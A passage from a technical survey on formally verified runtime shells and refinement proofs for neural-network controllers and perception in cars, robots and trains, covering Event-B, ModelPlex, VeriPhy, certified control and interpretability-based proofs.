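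## Shells that have been refined towards code

The SHELL operation for the toy car computes with exact real numbers, so no processor can run it as written. An engineer still has to choose a number format, compile the operation and connect it to a sensor and a motor, and a mistake in any of these steps can mean that the proof no longer holds for the running system. Four projects have done part of this work. None of them uses VDM, and there seems to be no published work that refines a shell around a neural network in VDM. The closest precedents use B and Event-B, which share VDM's states, invariants and proof obligations, or differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X.

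### A car controller in three Event-B machines

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) models a car that has to pull over by merging between other vehicles, changing lanes and stopping at a given point on the shoulder. In the car's Simplex controller, a decision module switches between a black-box advanced controller and a simple baseline controller. Earlier work had derived the conditions under which the baseline controller can safely finish each stage of the manoeuvre, but had not covered whether the decision module is correct.

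An Event-B model, called a machine, has variables, invariants and events. Each event has a guard, which must hold for the event to happen, and an action, which changes the variables. To refine a machine, the designer writes a more detailed one and matches each of its events to an event of the abstract machine. The main proof obligation is guard strengthening. Given the invariants,

concrete guard ⇒ abstract guard

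An Event-B guard describes what can happen, whereas a VDM precondition describes what callers may ask for, so this rule only appears to reverse VDM's domain rule. A guard also restricts the values that an event picks, such as the car's next position. In that role it acts as a VDM postcondition, which refinement may strengthen. An event that can never happen passes the rule trivially, just as an unsatisfiable postcondition passes VDM's result rule, and Kobayashi and colleagues describe no proof that at least one event is always possible.

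In the last stage of the manoeuvre, the car only has to stop at the target. Let x be its position, x_T the target, v its speed and b_min its comfortable braking rate. The central invariant is

x_T − x ≥ v² / (2·b_min)

At 10 metres per second, with comfortable braking of 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100/4 = 25 metres to stop. As long as the invariant holds, the baseline controller can still stop the car in time.

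The most abstract machine describes the whole controller with a single event, *run*, which gives the car a new position and speed once per cycle. The guard requires that the new position is not beyond the target, the new speed is between zero and the legal limit, the car could physically have reached both values, and the invariant still holds. The proof that *run* preserves the invariant is trivial because the guard already includes this condition. Later refinements address how a controller could achieve this.

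The next machine introduces the modules. It splits *run* into four events, according to which controller is active now and which will be active in the next cycle. The advanced controller is a black box and cannot be assumed to respect braking distances, so the event that hands control from it to the baseline controller drops the braking-distance condition from its guard. The proof has to recover that condition from a new invariant, which states that whenever the advanced controller is active, the remaining distance would still be enough for braking after a full cycle of maximum acceleration.

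The decision module has to look two cycles ahead to keep this invariant true. Suppose a cycle lasts one second and the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the car starts at 10 metres per second, one cycle of full acceleration takes it 11 metres further and raises its speed to 12 metres per second. It then needs 36 metres to stop, so the advanced controller may be active only if the target is at least 47 metres away. After two cycles of full acceleration, the car has covered 24 metres and needs another 49 to stop, or 73 in total. If the target is 60 metres away, the advanced controller may therefore finish its current cycle, but the baseline controller has to take over for the next.

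A check that looked only one cycle ahead would let the advanced controller continue at 50 metres from the target. Two seconds later the car could be 26 metres from the target and moving at 14 metres per second, too fast to stop comfortably. Kobayashi and colleagues found the two-cycle condition while trying to discharge the proof obligation for this invariant.

In the most detailed machine, the baseline controller cruises for (x_T − x)/v − v/(2·b_min) seconds and then brakes for v/b_min seconds. From 45 metres at 10 metres per second, it cruises for 2 seconds, covering 20 metres, and brakes for 5 seconds, covering the other 25. The detailed event fixes one next position and one next speed, and guard strengthening requires a proof that they fall within the range the abstract event allowed.

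In this model, the advanced controller's behaviour is "arbitrary" only within the rest of *run*'s guard. The ban on passing the target adds no assumption, because it follows from the invariant about full acceleration. The physical limits hold for any controller if the figures for the car are right. The speed limit is an assumption, because nothing in the model stops a network from accelerating past it, and the proof does not cover a network that does. In the notation of the monotonicity argument, the network has to refine something stronger than Any. A shell could cap the requested speed, but somebody would have to add the cap to the model and prove it.

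Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the three-machine pattern for the stage in which the car changes lanes behind another vehicle, which they assume drives at constant speed. Rodin, the standard Event-B toolset, generated the proof obligations, but the researchers had to discharge them all by hand because real numbers require a language extension that Rodin's automatic provers handle poorly. They do not report the number of obligations. The development ends with the manoeuvre model, which contains no code and treats the car's position and speed as known exactly. They suggest safety margins to account for sensor errors and mention further refinement into software as a possible next step.

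### Deriving the runtime check from a proof

In the Event-B model, people wrote the switching condition and then proved it. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how a theorem prover can produce the condition from a model it has already proved safe.

Mitsch and Platzer's example is a tank whose water level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. The controller runs at least every ε seconds and may choose any flow f with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, after which the level changes at the rate f. Engineers can prove that the tank in this model never overflows. To extend the result to a real tank by refinement, they would have to prove that the tank and its software refine the model, which requires an exact description of the tank. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no physical system has such a description, so they check each step as it happens instead of proving a result about all behaviour.

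The check asks whether the model could have made the step that the sensors observed. Write x, f and t for the level, flow and clock before the step, and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the values after it. In differential dynamic logic, ⟨α⟩F means that at least one run of the program α ends in a state where F holds, so the condition to check is

⟨model⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

A processor could not evaluate this between two control decisions, because the model contains a loop, free choices and a differential equation. ModelPlex hands it to the theorem prover as if it were a theorem. The prover replaces the loop with a single pass, substitutes the observed flow for the free choice and solves the differential equation. The formula is not true in general, so the proof cannot finish, and what remains is arithmetic on observed numbers:

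−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0

This arithmetic condition is the runtime check. Every simplification used to derive it was a proof step, so whenever the condition holds, the model has a matching run and the safety proof applies to what just happened. For example, if the maximum level is 10, the reading is 9.8 and the cycle lasts half a second, the check accepts an inflow of at most 0.4.

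People easily get such conditions wrong when they write them by hand. One mistake is to check the safety property itself, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, which raises the alarm only after the tank has overflowed. Another is to require t⁺ = 0 after the whole step because the model contains the assignment t := 0, even though the clock has been running since that assignment.

In practice, the check has parts that run at different times. The controller monitor checks only the decision, before the valves move, and substitutes a proved fallback if the decision fails. The model monitor compares the observed change with the model afterwards, too late to prevent it. ModelPlex can also derive a prediction monitor, which tests whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next cycle. The size has to be limited because no check can protect against arbitrary deviations from the model.

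For the toy car, Prebet and colleagues give the controller condition as p⁺ = p ∧ p + T·v⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0. The middle part, p + T·v⁺ > 0, is SHELL's test. The first part, p⁺ = p, requires that calling the network leave the position unchanged. The VDM proof assumed this, but the shell can now check it, provided the network cannot access the shell's memory.

### From the check to machine code

These conditions still refer to real numbers. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) automatically turns a model proved safe in KeYmaera X into a program for ARM or x64 processors, with a machine-checked proof for nearly every step.

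The running example is a robot in a corridor. It is d away from the nearest obstacle, has a top speed of V and makes a decision at least every ε seconds. The model lets it choose any speed up to V if d ≥ ε·V, and otherwise makes it stop. If V is 25 centimetres per second and ε is 220 milliseconds, the threshold is 5.5 centimetres. This rule is cruder than the toy car's envelope, because the robot has to stop when it is 5 centimetres from an obstacle, even though at 10 centimetres per second it would travel only 2.2 centimetres before the next decision.

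VeriPhy uses the model to generate a shell, which Bohrer and colleagues call a sandbox. In each cycle the sandbox gets a speed from an external controller, applies the controller monitor, substitutes the fallback if necessary, sends the result to the motors, reads the sensors and compares the movement with the model. In the safety proof, the external controller may return any real number, which is the unconstrained specification again. The theorem that the sandbox is safe corresponds to line 1 of the monotonicity argument.

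The pipeline then replaces real numbers with pairs of 32-bit integers that enclose them. Sums that grow too large become plus or minus infinity, which is still a correct bound. A comparison can now be true, false or unknown. For example, if one value lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 3, either could be larger, so the result is unknown. The sandbox treats an unknown result from the controller monitor as a failure and uses the fallback.

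A VDM retrieve function could not express this step, because a pair of integers stands for every real number between them. Bohrer and colleagues instead prove that for each step the integer program can take, the real-number program has a step that ends within the resulting bounds. This has the same form as the relational rule that Jones keeps for rare cases, but shells that measure the physical world normally seem to need such a rule.

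In the last step, they write the loop in CakeML, a dialect of the programming language ML whose compiler has been proved correct. They prove that the loop implements the sandbox, and the compiler's correctness theorem extends this result to the machine code. The program may still halt if it runs out of memory. These later proofs hold for every sandbox, so a new model needs only its own initial safety proof.

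Bohrer and colleagues are unusually explicit about what they still trust: the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code), some definitions they translated by hand from one prover to the other, a parser, the software that decides questions of real arithmetic, and the memory barrier between the external controller and the sandbox. They also trust the drivers. About 150 lines of logic specify how the sensors and motors should respond, but the user writes the driver code, and nobody verifies that it meets this specification. Their robot's distance sensor had only a Python driver, which took up most of each 180 to 220 millisecond cycle. The proof assumes exact readings, but the sensor could be off by 3 centimetres, so they kept a safety margin of about that size.

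In a test, the sandbox ran on a small Raspberry Pi robot that started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. One external controller behaved correctly, and another sped up to the maximum near the obstacle. The fallback engaged at about 4.6 centimetres, and the robot stopped at about 2.6. In simulations with malicious obstacles or large disturbances, the comparison with the model detected the violation. The sandbox cannot guarantee safety at that point, so it leaves its loop and calls the user's recovery code.

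Both external controllers were simple programs, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a sandbox would interrupt a neural network. The safety proof would not change with a network, but the user would have to add a timer to enforce the deadline, because the generated loop waits for the external controller. If the network never returned a result, the last approved speed would stay in force. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, follow-up work extended the approach to robots that follow waypoints and to a wider range of models.

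### Checking a railway network's answer

In the car and the robot, the shell checks an action. Many railway engineers instead want to use a network for perception, for example to tell from a camera image whether the track ahead is clear, so the shell has to check a claim about the world.

*New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) presents an approach that the railway software firm CLEARSY developed for the International Union of Railways (UIC). It builds on certified control, an architecture that Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2021. The network outputs its answer with a certificate containing the evidence that a small conventional program needs to confirm the answer, so only that program has to be correct.

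Here the certificate is a path, the network's estimate of where the track runs in the image from a front camera. The safety controller takes the image from another camera and searches for rails along the edges of that path. It then tests whether the two lines fit a pair of parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart, with curves and slopes that a railway can have, and calculates how far the path extends. If a test fails, it reports a free distance of zero. The comparison also detects camera faults, because the paths agree only if both cameras work and point the right way.

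The safety property, P1, requires the reported distance never to exceed the distance that is really free. Henon breaks it down as follows:

- P2: a path that the controller accepts is in fact free track.
- P2th: the geometric formulas for the distance are correct.
- P2code: the controller implements the formulas without bugs.
- P2hard: the compiled controller runs on hardware that does not corrupt it.

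None of these properties refers to the network. P2code suits the B method, in which developers refine an abstract machine by proved steps until a translator can turn it into code. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, report that B has been used in industry for more than 25 years. Lecomte (2025), in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, describes the controller as developed in B and deployed on a safety-grade computing platform.

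P2hard depends on that platform. In an earlier account of CLEARSY's product, *Low Cost High Integrity Platform*, Lecomte (2020) explains that the program runs until the platform detects a misbehaviour and switches off its outputs. Because its developers do not assume that the code generators and compilers are free of defects, they rely on the platform to detect when the running program's behaviour diverges. VeriPhy instead proves the compiler correct beforehand. Switching off the outputs works for a train because it can bring the train to a stop, but an aircraft would need a different safe response.

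P2 is the weakest part of the argument. Henon argues that nothing except free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart in front of the train. No refinement proof can establish that, because it is a claim about everything that might lie on a railway. A low object between the rails that hides neither of them would apparently pass the test as described. Henon also mentions that multiple tracks need extra care. A neighbouring track has the same gauge, and beyond a set of points the network might mark the branch that the train will not take.

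CLEARSY trained the network, a standard image-segmentation model called U-Net, on 650 images from a train simulation game, and it reached about 90 per cent accuracy. Henon calls the training set small and unbalanced. The distances were inaccurate because the cameras had no zoom, and a real system would combine several kinds of sensor. The presentation does not report how often the controller accepted a good path or a bad one. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) says the prototype showed that the approach is reliable, which goes beyond these results. Lecomte more accurately describes the prototype as ongoing work that leaves out full certification. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026), which Lecomte co-wrote, still treats combining AI with formal methods as a future prospect.

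Henon's most useful observation is that the method suits problems whose answers are easier to verify than to find. Finding the track in an arbitrary image is hard, but once someone has marked it, a program only has to look for edges along two lines and do some geometry to check it. Sha's sorting example has the same property. But no simple calculation on the image would confirm a claim that a pedestrian is about to step onto the track.

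### A B model as the running shield

Gruteser and colleagues wrote a B model of a train in a shunting yard and used it directly as the shield, without refining it into code. ProB, a tool that animates and checks B models, executes the model. They therefore have to trust ProB's interpreter, which is acceptable for a demonstration, but certifying it for use on a train would take a lot of work.

They had verified the steering part of the model on the assumption that perception works perfectly. To find out what happens when it doesn't, they connected a real object-detection network from the YOLO family and let it drive the simulation. The shield uses a map of the yard to ignore signals that the network reports where none should be, and to stop the train if the network detects no signal where the map has one.

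The demonstrator also includes a certificate checker from *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023). The signs show similar shapes at different angles, and one means stop while the others permit the train to pass. The network's certificate consists of the image, the type of sign and a box around the sign. The checker searches the box for two separate outlines of similar size and orientation, and compares their angle with the expected one, which is 0 degrees for the stop sign and 45 or 90 for the others. On 28,283 artificial images, the checker reduced the false detections of the smallest of three networks from 4,597 to 2, but also reduced its correct detections from 25,514 to 21,714. Roßbach and Leuschel made the images by pasting a few distorted signs onto railway scenes, so results might be worse on real signs. They have not yet verified the checker,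 which is a Python prototype.

Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each combination of the checker and the shield. With neither safeguard, every run was safe, because the network kept detecting stop signals that did not exist and the train halted after about 6 units of distance. With the checker alone, the train travelled 221 units on average, but only 63.2 per cent of runs were safe. With the shield alone, it travelled 248 units and 82.8 per cent of runs were safe. Using both safeguards reduced the share of safe runs to 63.0 per cent.

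That last result surprised the researchers, who traced it to stop signs that the checker had wrongly rejected. If the network correctly read a signal as permission to pass and the signal then changed to stop, the shield no longer stepped in, so the train ran through when the checker rejected the stop sign. When the researchers exempted stop signs from the checker, 80.4 per cent of runs were safe.

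A shell around an action can discard a bad proposal and brake, but a shell around a perception can safely discard it only if the machine becomes more cautious when it receives no report. The free-track controller meets this condition because a rejected path means a distance of zero. In the shunting yard, however, the steering system treats a rejected stop sign as a clear line. The steering proof assumed correct detections, and a checker that deletes true ones breaks that assumption, as a bad network does.

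The percentages mean little for real trains, because the researchers picked still images from videos to match the model's state and have not simulated a continuous journey. There may be a route to code. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) uses formal B models as shields for a highway-driving agent and extends a generator that turns B models into Java, JavaScript or C++, but it uses the generated code to check and demonstrate models.

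### How far each shell got

| Project | Specification | Refinement steps | Route to an executable | Trusted parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Event-B machine for the whole car controller | Two, proved by hand in Rodin: to modules, then to manoeuvres | None yet | The network's respect for the speed limit, exact sensing, constant speeds of other cars |
| Mitsch and Platzer; Bohrer and colleagues | Model of robot and motion, proved safe in KeYmaera X | Proved from model to sandbox, to integer bounds, to CakeML | Verified compiler | Prover cores, arithmetic solver, parser, drivers, memory barrier |
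| Henon; Lecomte | Reported distance never exceeds free distance | Chain of properties, with the controller developed in B | Safety-grade platform that detects faults as it runs | The claim that only free track looks like free track |
| Gruteser and colleagues | B model of steering, signals and yard | None | ProB executes the model | ProB, the map, the simulated surroundings, the unverified checker |

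Only VeriPhy has a proof that reaches machine code, and it was developed without a neural network as the controller. Adding one looks like an engineering task, because the proof already allows the external controller to return anything. A VDM team starting from SHELL would have more to do. It would need the relational form of reification to get from real numbers to machine arithmetic, a separate proof about motion, and a verified route from VDM-SL to machine code, which the existing VDM generators do not provide. It might be quicker to validate the specification in VDM, rewrite it as a KeYmaera X model and use VeriPhy for the remaining steps, but someone would then have to show that the two models agree.

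## The view that a trained network leaves refinement nothing to work on

The shells described so far keep the network outside the proof. A more ambitious team might make the network the last step of a VDM development, specifying what it should do and proving that the trained weights refine that specification. The objection is that VDM's rules need things that training does not supply: an abstract operation to refine, a retrieve function, intermediate designs, a program that stays the same from month to month, and an argument that covers every input.

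No amount of computing would provide some of the things refinement needs, while others only take a lot of computing, and that amount can fall. The objection is strongest for perception, where nobody has a specification to start from. For a controller whose inputs are a few physical quantities, the remaining difficulty is mostly the amount of computing required.

### No postcondition for perception

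The result rule compares a concrete postcondition with an abstract one, so somebody has to write the abstract one first. For the toy car it is p + T·v > 0. For a network that reports whether a camera image shows a pedestrian, a VDM engineer could get this far:

```
DETECT (img : Image) res : bool
  pre   true
  post  res <=> (img shows a pedestrian)
```

The phrase in brackets is English, and nobody knows how to replace it with a condition on pixel values. The engineer instead has a collection of labelled images. The postcondition "if img is one of these 100,000 images, then res is its label" is precise and satisfiable, but it permits any answer for new images from the camera.

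In an early statement of the problem, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues called it "very hard, if not impossible" to specify a task that mimics human perception, but they did not extend this to every network. A network that sorts a list has the same specification as any other sorting program, and a network that maps a few numbers to a command can have an ordinary precondition and postcondition.

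Writing the specification as a formula over pixels is possible in a trivial sense, because a sufficiently accurate network is such a formula. But it would have millions of terms, and the team could validate it only by trying it on images, which is how they would have tested the network anyway. Refinement is worth the effort when people can understand the specification better than the design.

Engineers can write down some properties that a good detector should have, and Seshia and colleagues list several, including robustness (a small change to the image should not change the output) and semantic invariance (moving the object to the left or enlarging it should not change the output). These are worth checking, but a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image has both. Like confidentiality, both properties also depend on comparing runs, which a VDM postcondition cannot do.

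The whole vehicle is much easier to specify. For an automatic braking system, Seshia and colleagues require that whenever the car is moving, its distance to every obstacle exceeds a minimum Δ. The difficulty is dividing this requirement between the detector and the brakes. The requirement implies that the detector must report an obstacle whenever one is within braking distance. That condition is precise, but it refers to objects on the road, and the detector's input is an image. Seshia and colleagues could derive constraints on the network's inputs from the vehicle's specification, but they treat these as a guide to where to look for failures, not as a specification of the network.

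They also suggest describing scenes by their contents, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and using a rendering function R to turn each scene s into an image R(s). The postcondition for DETECT could then require "true" for R(s) whenever s contains a pedestrian. This is a real specification, but it covers only images that R can produce. VDM's retrieve function would run the other way, from the image to the scene, so it would itself be the perfect pedestrian detector that the team wanted the network to be.

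Engineers can also learn the missing condition by training a second classifier to detect some property of the input, such as a bend in the road, from values in the network's later layers. They then use the classifier's output as a precondition. The proof covers the images that the classifier accepts, which may not be exactly the images that show a bend.

### No retrieve function

Nobody has a general way to translate a network's weights or activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output) into the abstract state of a specification. Many controllers don't need one, because the weights are constants, like the text of a program, and a memoryless network discards its activations after each call. Such a network has no state to translate, and Jones notes that reification leaves the inputs and results of operations unchanged. Adequacy then holds trivially, and only the domain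 and result rules remain. This was the case for ANY in the toy car.

Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, builds this restriction into a method for robot software. The method replaces controllers with neural networks only if they are memoryless and run once per cycle. If a robot's model contains no such controller, engineers first refine the model until it does. In the case study, a network replaces a conventional controller on a Segway robot, and the proof has to show that the new system's outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of the old ones.

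The difficulty arises when the network has memory. Suppose a car must wait from when a pedestrian steps off the kerb until they reach the other side, even if a van hides them for two seconds. In VDM, the state needs one variable, `crossing : bool`. A recurrent network, which passes some of its activations on to its next call, might store 256 numbers instead. To prove that the car keeps waiting, a team needs a function that maps those 256 numbers to true or false, and must show that every step of the network changes the function's value as the specification requires.

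A shell could store `crossing` in ordinary memory and use a network that has no memory. But the shell would have to update `crossing` when somebody steps off the kerb, and only the network can detect that. The problem of the missing retrieve function therefore again comes down to the missing specification of perception.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, and their theory of causal abstraction is very close to data reification. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a suitable map takes the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires this map to be surjective, which is the condition VDM calls adequacy. In place of the result rule, causal abstraction has the condition that overwriting a value inside the network must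 have the same effect as overwriting the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

People who build a network by hand to run a given algorithm know from the start how its parts map to the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) works through such a case, then considers a network trained on the same task. Looking at the trained network's weights gives no insight into whether it runs the algorithm, so researchers have to search for a map.

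Finding a map from a network onto an algorithm may prove little if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such maps exist between any network and any algorithm. It also reported maps that scored 100 per cent on language models with random, untrained weights, although those models could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with the right name. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, but that assumes that networks store information linearly, and the paper cites growing evidence that they do not always do so.

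This is more damaging to interpretability than to refinement. VDM allows a retrieve function to be arbitrarily complicated. If the rules hold for every state, the refinement is valid, because the rules compare the actual results of the operations. But the researchers scored their maps on a sample of cases, and a flexible enough map can score well on almost any network, so a high score is poor evidence that the result rule holds.

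### No designs between the specification and the weights

In the multiplication example, the designer fixed the condition mp ≥ 0 between COPYPOS and POSMULT before either of them had any code.

Training has no such stage. It searches for weights w that minimise a score such as

L(w) = (1/m) · Σ loss(w, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ·R(w)

Here the sum runs over m examples, each with an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ, and R is a penalty, weighted by λ, that favours simpler networks. The errors in this score depend on the output of the whole network, so they do not determine what any one layer should do.

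A network with one neuron in each of two layers computes b·max(0, a·p). For positive p, it returns 6p if a = 2 and b = 3, and also if a = 6 and b = 1. Combining the first layer of the first version with the second layer of the second version would give 2p, because each layer is right only in combination with its own partner. Neither layer has a specification that a replacement could refine, so the monotonicity that lets VDM teams work on parts separately cannot be applied inside the network.

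VDM does not require small steps, so the obstacle here is the effort needed for the proof. Jones points out that a designer could in theory go from specification to program in one step, with a single, probably difficult, proof. A trained network is a mathematical function, so the result rule is well defined for the whole network, and network verifiers try to prove statements of this kind.

A team could also apply VDM to the training program. Seshia and colleagues mention work that used an interactive theorem prover to find errors in machine-learning software. Such a proof might show that the program computes the score and adjusts the weights as intended. The program would still be correct if it returned weights that made the controller drive the car into the wall, because a low average error on m examples is a different specification from SAFE.

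### Matching every example is not enough

How different can be seen in a network small enough to write out. The toy car has T = 0.5, so SAFE requires p + 0.5·v > 0. Suppose the training examples come from a cautious driver who approaches the wall at v = −p, and that they cover the positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. The following function is a network with four neurons in its hidden layer:

f(p) = −max(0, p) − 4·max(0, p − 1) + 8·max(0, p − 1.5) − 4·max(0, p − 2)

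| Position p | Driver's velocity | Network's velocity f(p) | p + 0.5·f(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | no example | −3.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −4 | −4 | 2 |

The network matches all four examples exactly, so its training error is zero. Extra tests at 2.5 and 3.5 would also pass. But the postcondition fails for every position from 4/3 to 1.6, and a car that starts a cycle at 1.5 ends it a quarter of a metre past the wall.

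A test at 1.5 would reveal the dip in this network, but more examples do not remove the problem, because a narrower, steeper dip can fit between any two of them. The examples can rule out such a dip only if somebody also proves a limit on how steeply f can change, and that limit has to come from the weights.

In practice, training on these four points would more likely produce something close to a straight line. But the result rule covers whatever training produces, and small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can flip the answers of networks that do well on ordinary tests. Tests on random samples can support a claim about how often a network fails, as long as later inputs come from the same distribution, but S ⊑ C requires that the network never fail on an input that the precondition admits.

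Agreement on examples amounts to the result rule when the examples include every possible input. Testing every input is feasible for some small networks, but a network that takes greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, would need 256⁷⁸⁴ runs.

### Proofs from reverse-engineered networks

Interpretability researchers answer much of this by arguing that if they can find out how a network works, they can use the explanation to write a proof that covers every input without having to test each one. This would in effect reconstruct the design steps that training skipped.

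Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on networks that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models), each with a single layer and internal vectors of 32 numbers, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. They found from the weights that the attention the network gives a number grows about 3.4-fold with each step up in value. The largest number therefore gets most of the attention, and the network copies it to the output.

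The most direct proof runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, which takes around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses lists that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on every such list that corresponds to a given list, it is right on that list too. This cuts the work to about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

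Proofs that rely on more of the explanation are shorter still, but guarantee less. One with about 2²¹ operations guarantees 70.2 per cent. Another, which simplifies more of the network, guarantees 28 per cent, and some variants guarantee practically nothing. The explanation is never quite exact, so each simplification leaves a small error. Nobody knows how these errors combine, so the proof must allow for the worst case, which can be orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Gross and colleagues expect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small.

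*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that adds two numbers modulo 59. It shows that the network's 512 neurons approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent, but the upper bound that the paper proves from the weights, without running every input, was 48 to 70 per cent. The paper counts any bound below 100 per cent as informative. That threshold is fair for testing an explanation but far too loose for a controller.

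Both groups wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to generate them, using a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe the activations of many layers as combinations of shared features. The features could play the part of VDM's abstract state. The proof works through the network layer by layer, with the error bound

εₗ ≤ Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + (new error in layer l)

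where Kₗ limits how much layer l can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 3 in each of four layers, an early error would grow 81-fold. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gives informative bounds within a single layer of one type, but none for the whole model. The paper describes the procedure as not yet practical for large models.

These proofs supply a decomposition after the fact, and they cover all inputs instead of a sample. But they guarantee only that the network is correct on some percentage of inputs, while refinement requires correctness on every input the precondition allows. The domain rule forbids a team from narrowing the precondition to the inputs on which the proof succeeds. A shell could instead test whether each input is one of these and use the fallback if it isn't, provided the test is quick enough. *Validating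 Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) gives axioms for when an explanation captures what a network computes part by part, but they require only an approximate match.

The proofs have succeeded on tasks that did not need a network. Finding the largest number and adding modulo 59 both have one-line specifications, and a conventional program for either would take a few minutes to write. None of this work addresses how to specify perception.

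### What survives retraining

Retraining leaves the shell proof intact, but it invalidates any proof that depends on the old weights. Gross and colleagues avoid part of this problem by splitting each proof in two. They first prove that, for any weights, a certain calculation never returns more than the true accuracy, and then run that calculation on a particular network's weights. After retraining, only the calculation has to be repeated, as Gross and colleagues did for all 151 networks.

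The repeated calculation always gives a valid bound, but the bound may be useless. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The verifier uses an explanation of the network to build an idealised version, whose symmetry lets it be checked in a single run. It then bounds how far the real network can differ from that version. This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input.

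The verifier guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but for about half the guaranteed accuracy was close to zero. Testing every input showed an average accuracy of 100 per cent. The networks without a guarantee worked just as well, but many of them had learned something that deviated from the explanation. A new explanation might cover them, but someone would have to find it.

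So a proof carries over when retraining happens to produce the same algorithm. For networks this small, a team could retrain until one passes, which at a rate of 45 per cent would take a little over two attempts on average. The problem with instability is therefore the extra training time, which would be much greater for a network that takes weeks to train.

### Networks that cannot break the constraint

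Another reply is to design the network so that its output satisfies the postcondition whatever the weights are. For the toy car, let u be the number that the trained layers produce, let V be a speed limit, and let σ be the sigmoid function, which turns any real number into one between 0 and 1. A fixed last layer then computes

v = −p/T + (V + p/T)·σ(u)

The result always lies between −p/T and V. Substituting it into the envelope gives p + T·v = (p + T·V)·σ(u), which is positive for every u. With p = 2, T = 0.5 and V = 10, the network can output any velocity between −4 and 10, and no training can make it output −5.

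The proof covers every input, including those between the examples, and it still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the trained weights. It needs no retrieve function and no specifications for the earlier layers. As with any shell, the proof must still account for machine arithmetic. For a very negative u, a processor rounds σ(u) to zero, so the velocity becomes exactly −4 and p + T·v > 0 fails. Engineers would have to leave a small margin at the lower end to prevent this.

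In refinement terms, the last layer is a shell. Everything before it only has to refine Any, and the layer's fixed formula enforces the constraint. Unlike a shell that overrides the network's outputs after training, this layer is present during training, so the network learns to steer with the constraint in place.

The method works best when the safe actions form a simple shape. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or right but cannot drive straight ahead, the safe steering angles form two separate intervals. A smooth last layer cannot cover both intervals without also covering the gap, so the designer has to add conventional code to choose between them.

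Some network designs can guarantee properties that an ordinary shell cannot. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a network that approves loans, in which, if two applicants differ only in income, the network should not approve only the one who earns less. A shell that sees one application at a time cannot enforce this. But if every weight on the paths from income to the output is zero or positive, and the functions between the layers never decrease, a higher income can never lower the score. Architectures can enforce symmetry in a similar way. Wu and colleagues' networks had to learn symmetry, and the proof failed for some that had learned it imperfectly.

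All these designs start from a constraint that can be written in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. A last layer can ensure that the car brakes whenever the detector outputs "pedestrian", but not that the detector outputs "pedestrian" whenever a person is standing in the road, because there is still no formula for which inputs show a person.

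## The view that the network itself can be proved to meet a specification

A team that has proved a shell for a controller already has a specification for the network inside it, although nobody can write a postcondition for spotting pedestrians. The toy car's envelope, p + T·v > 0, contains only the network's input p, its output v and a constant. If the network's output meets that condition for every p > 0, the shell's test never fails and the engineers can remove the test. They have then proved S ⊑ N instead of S ⊑ Shell(N).

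Whether the network itself meets a specification depends on its weights, so this is much harder to prove than Any ⊑ N. The approach suits networks that compute a command from a few measured quantities.

### From a proved envelope to a proved network

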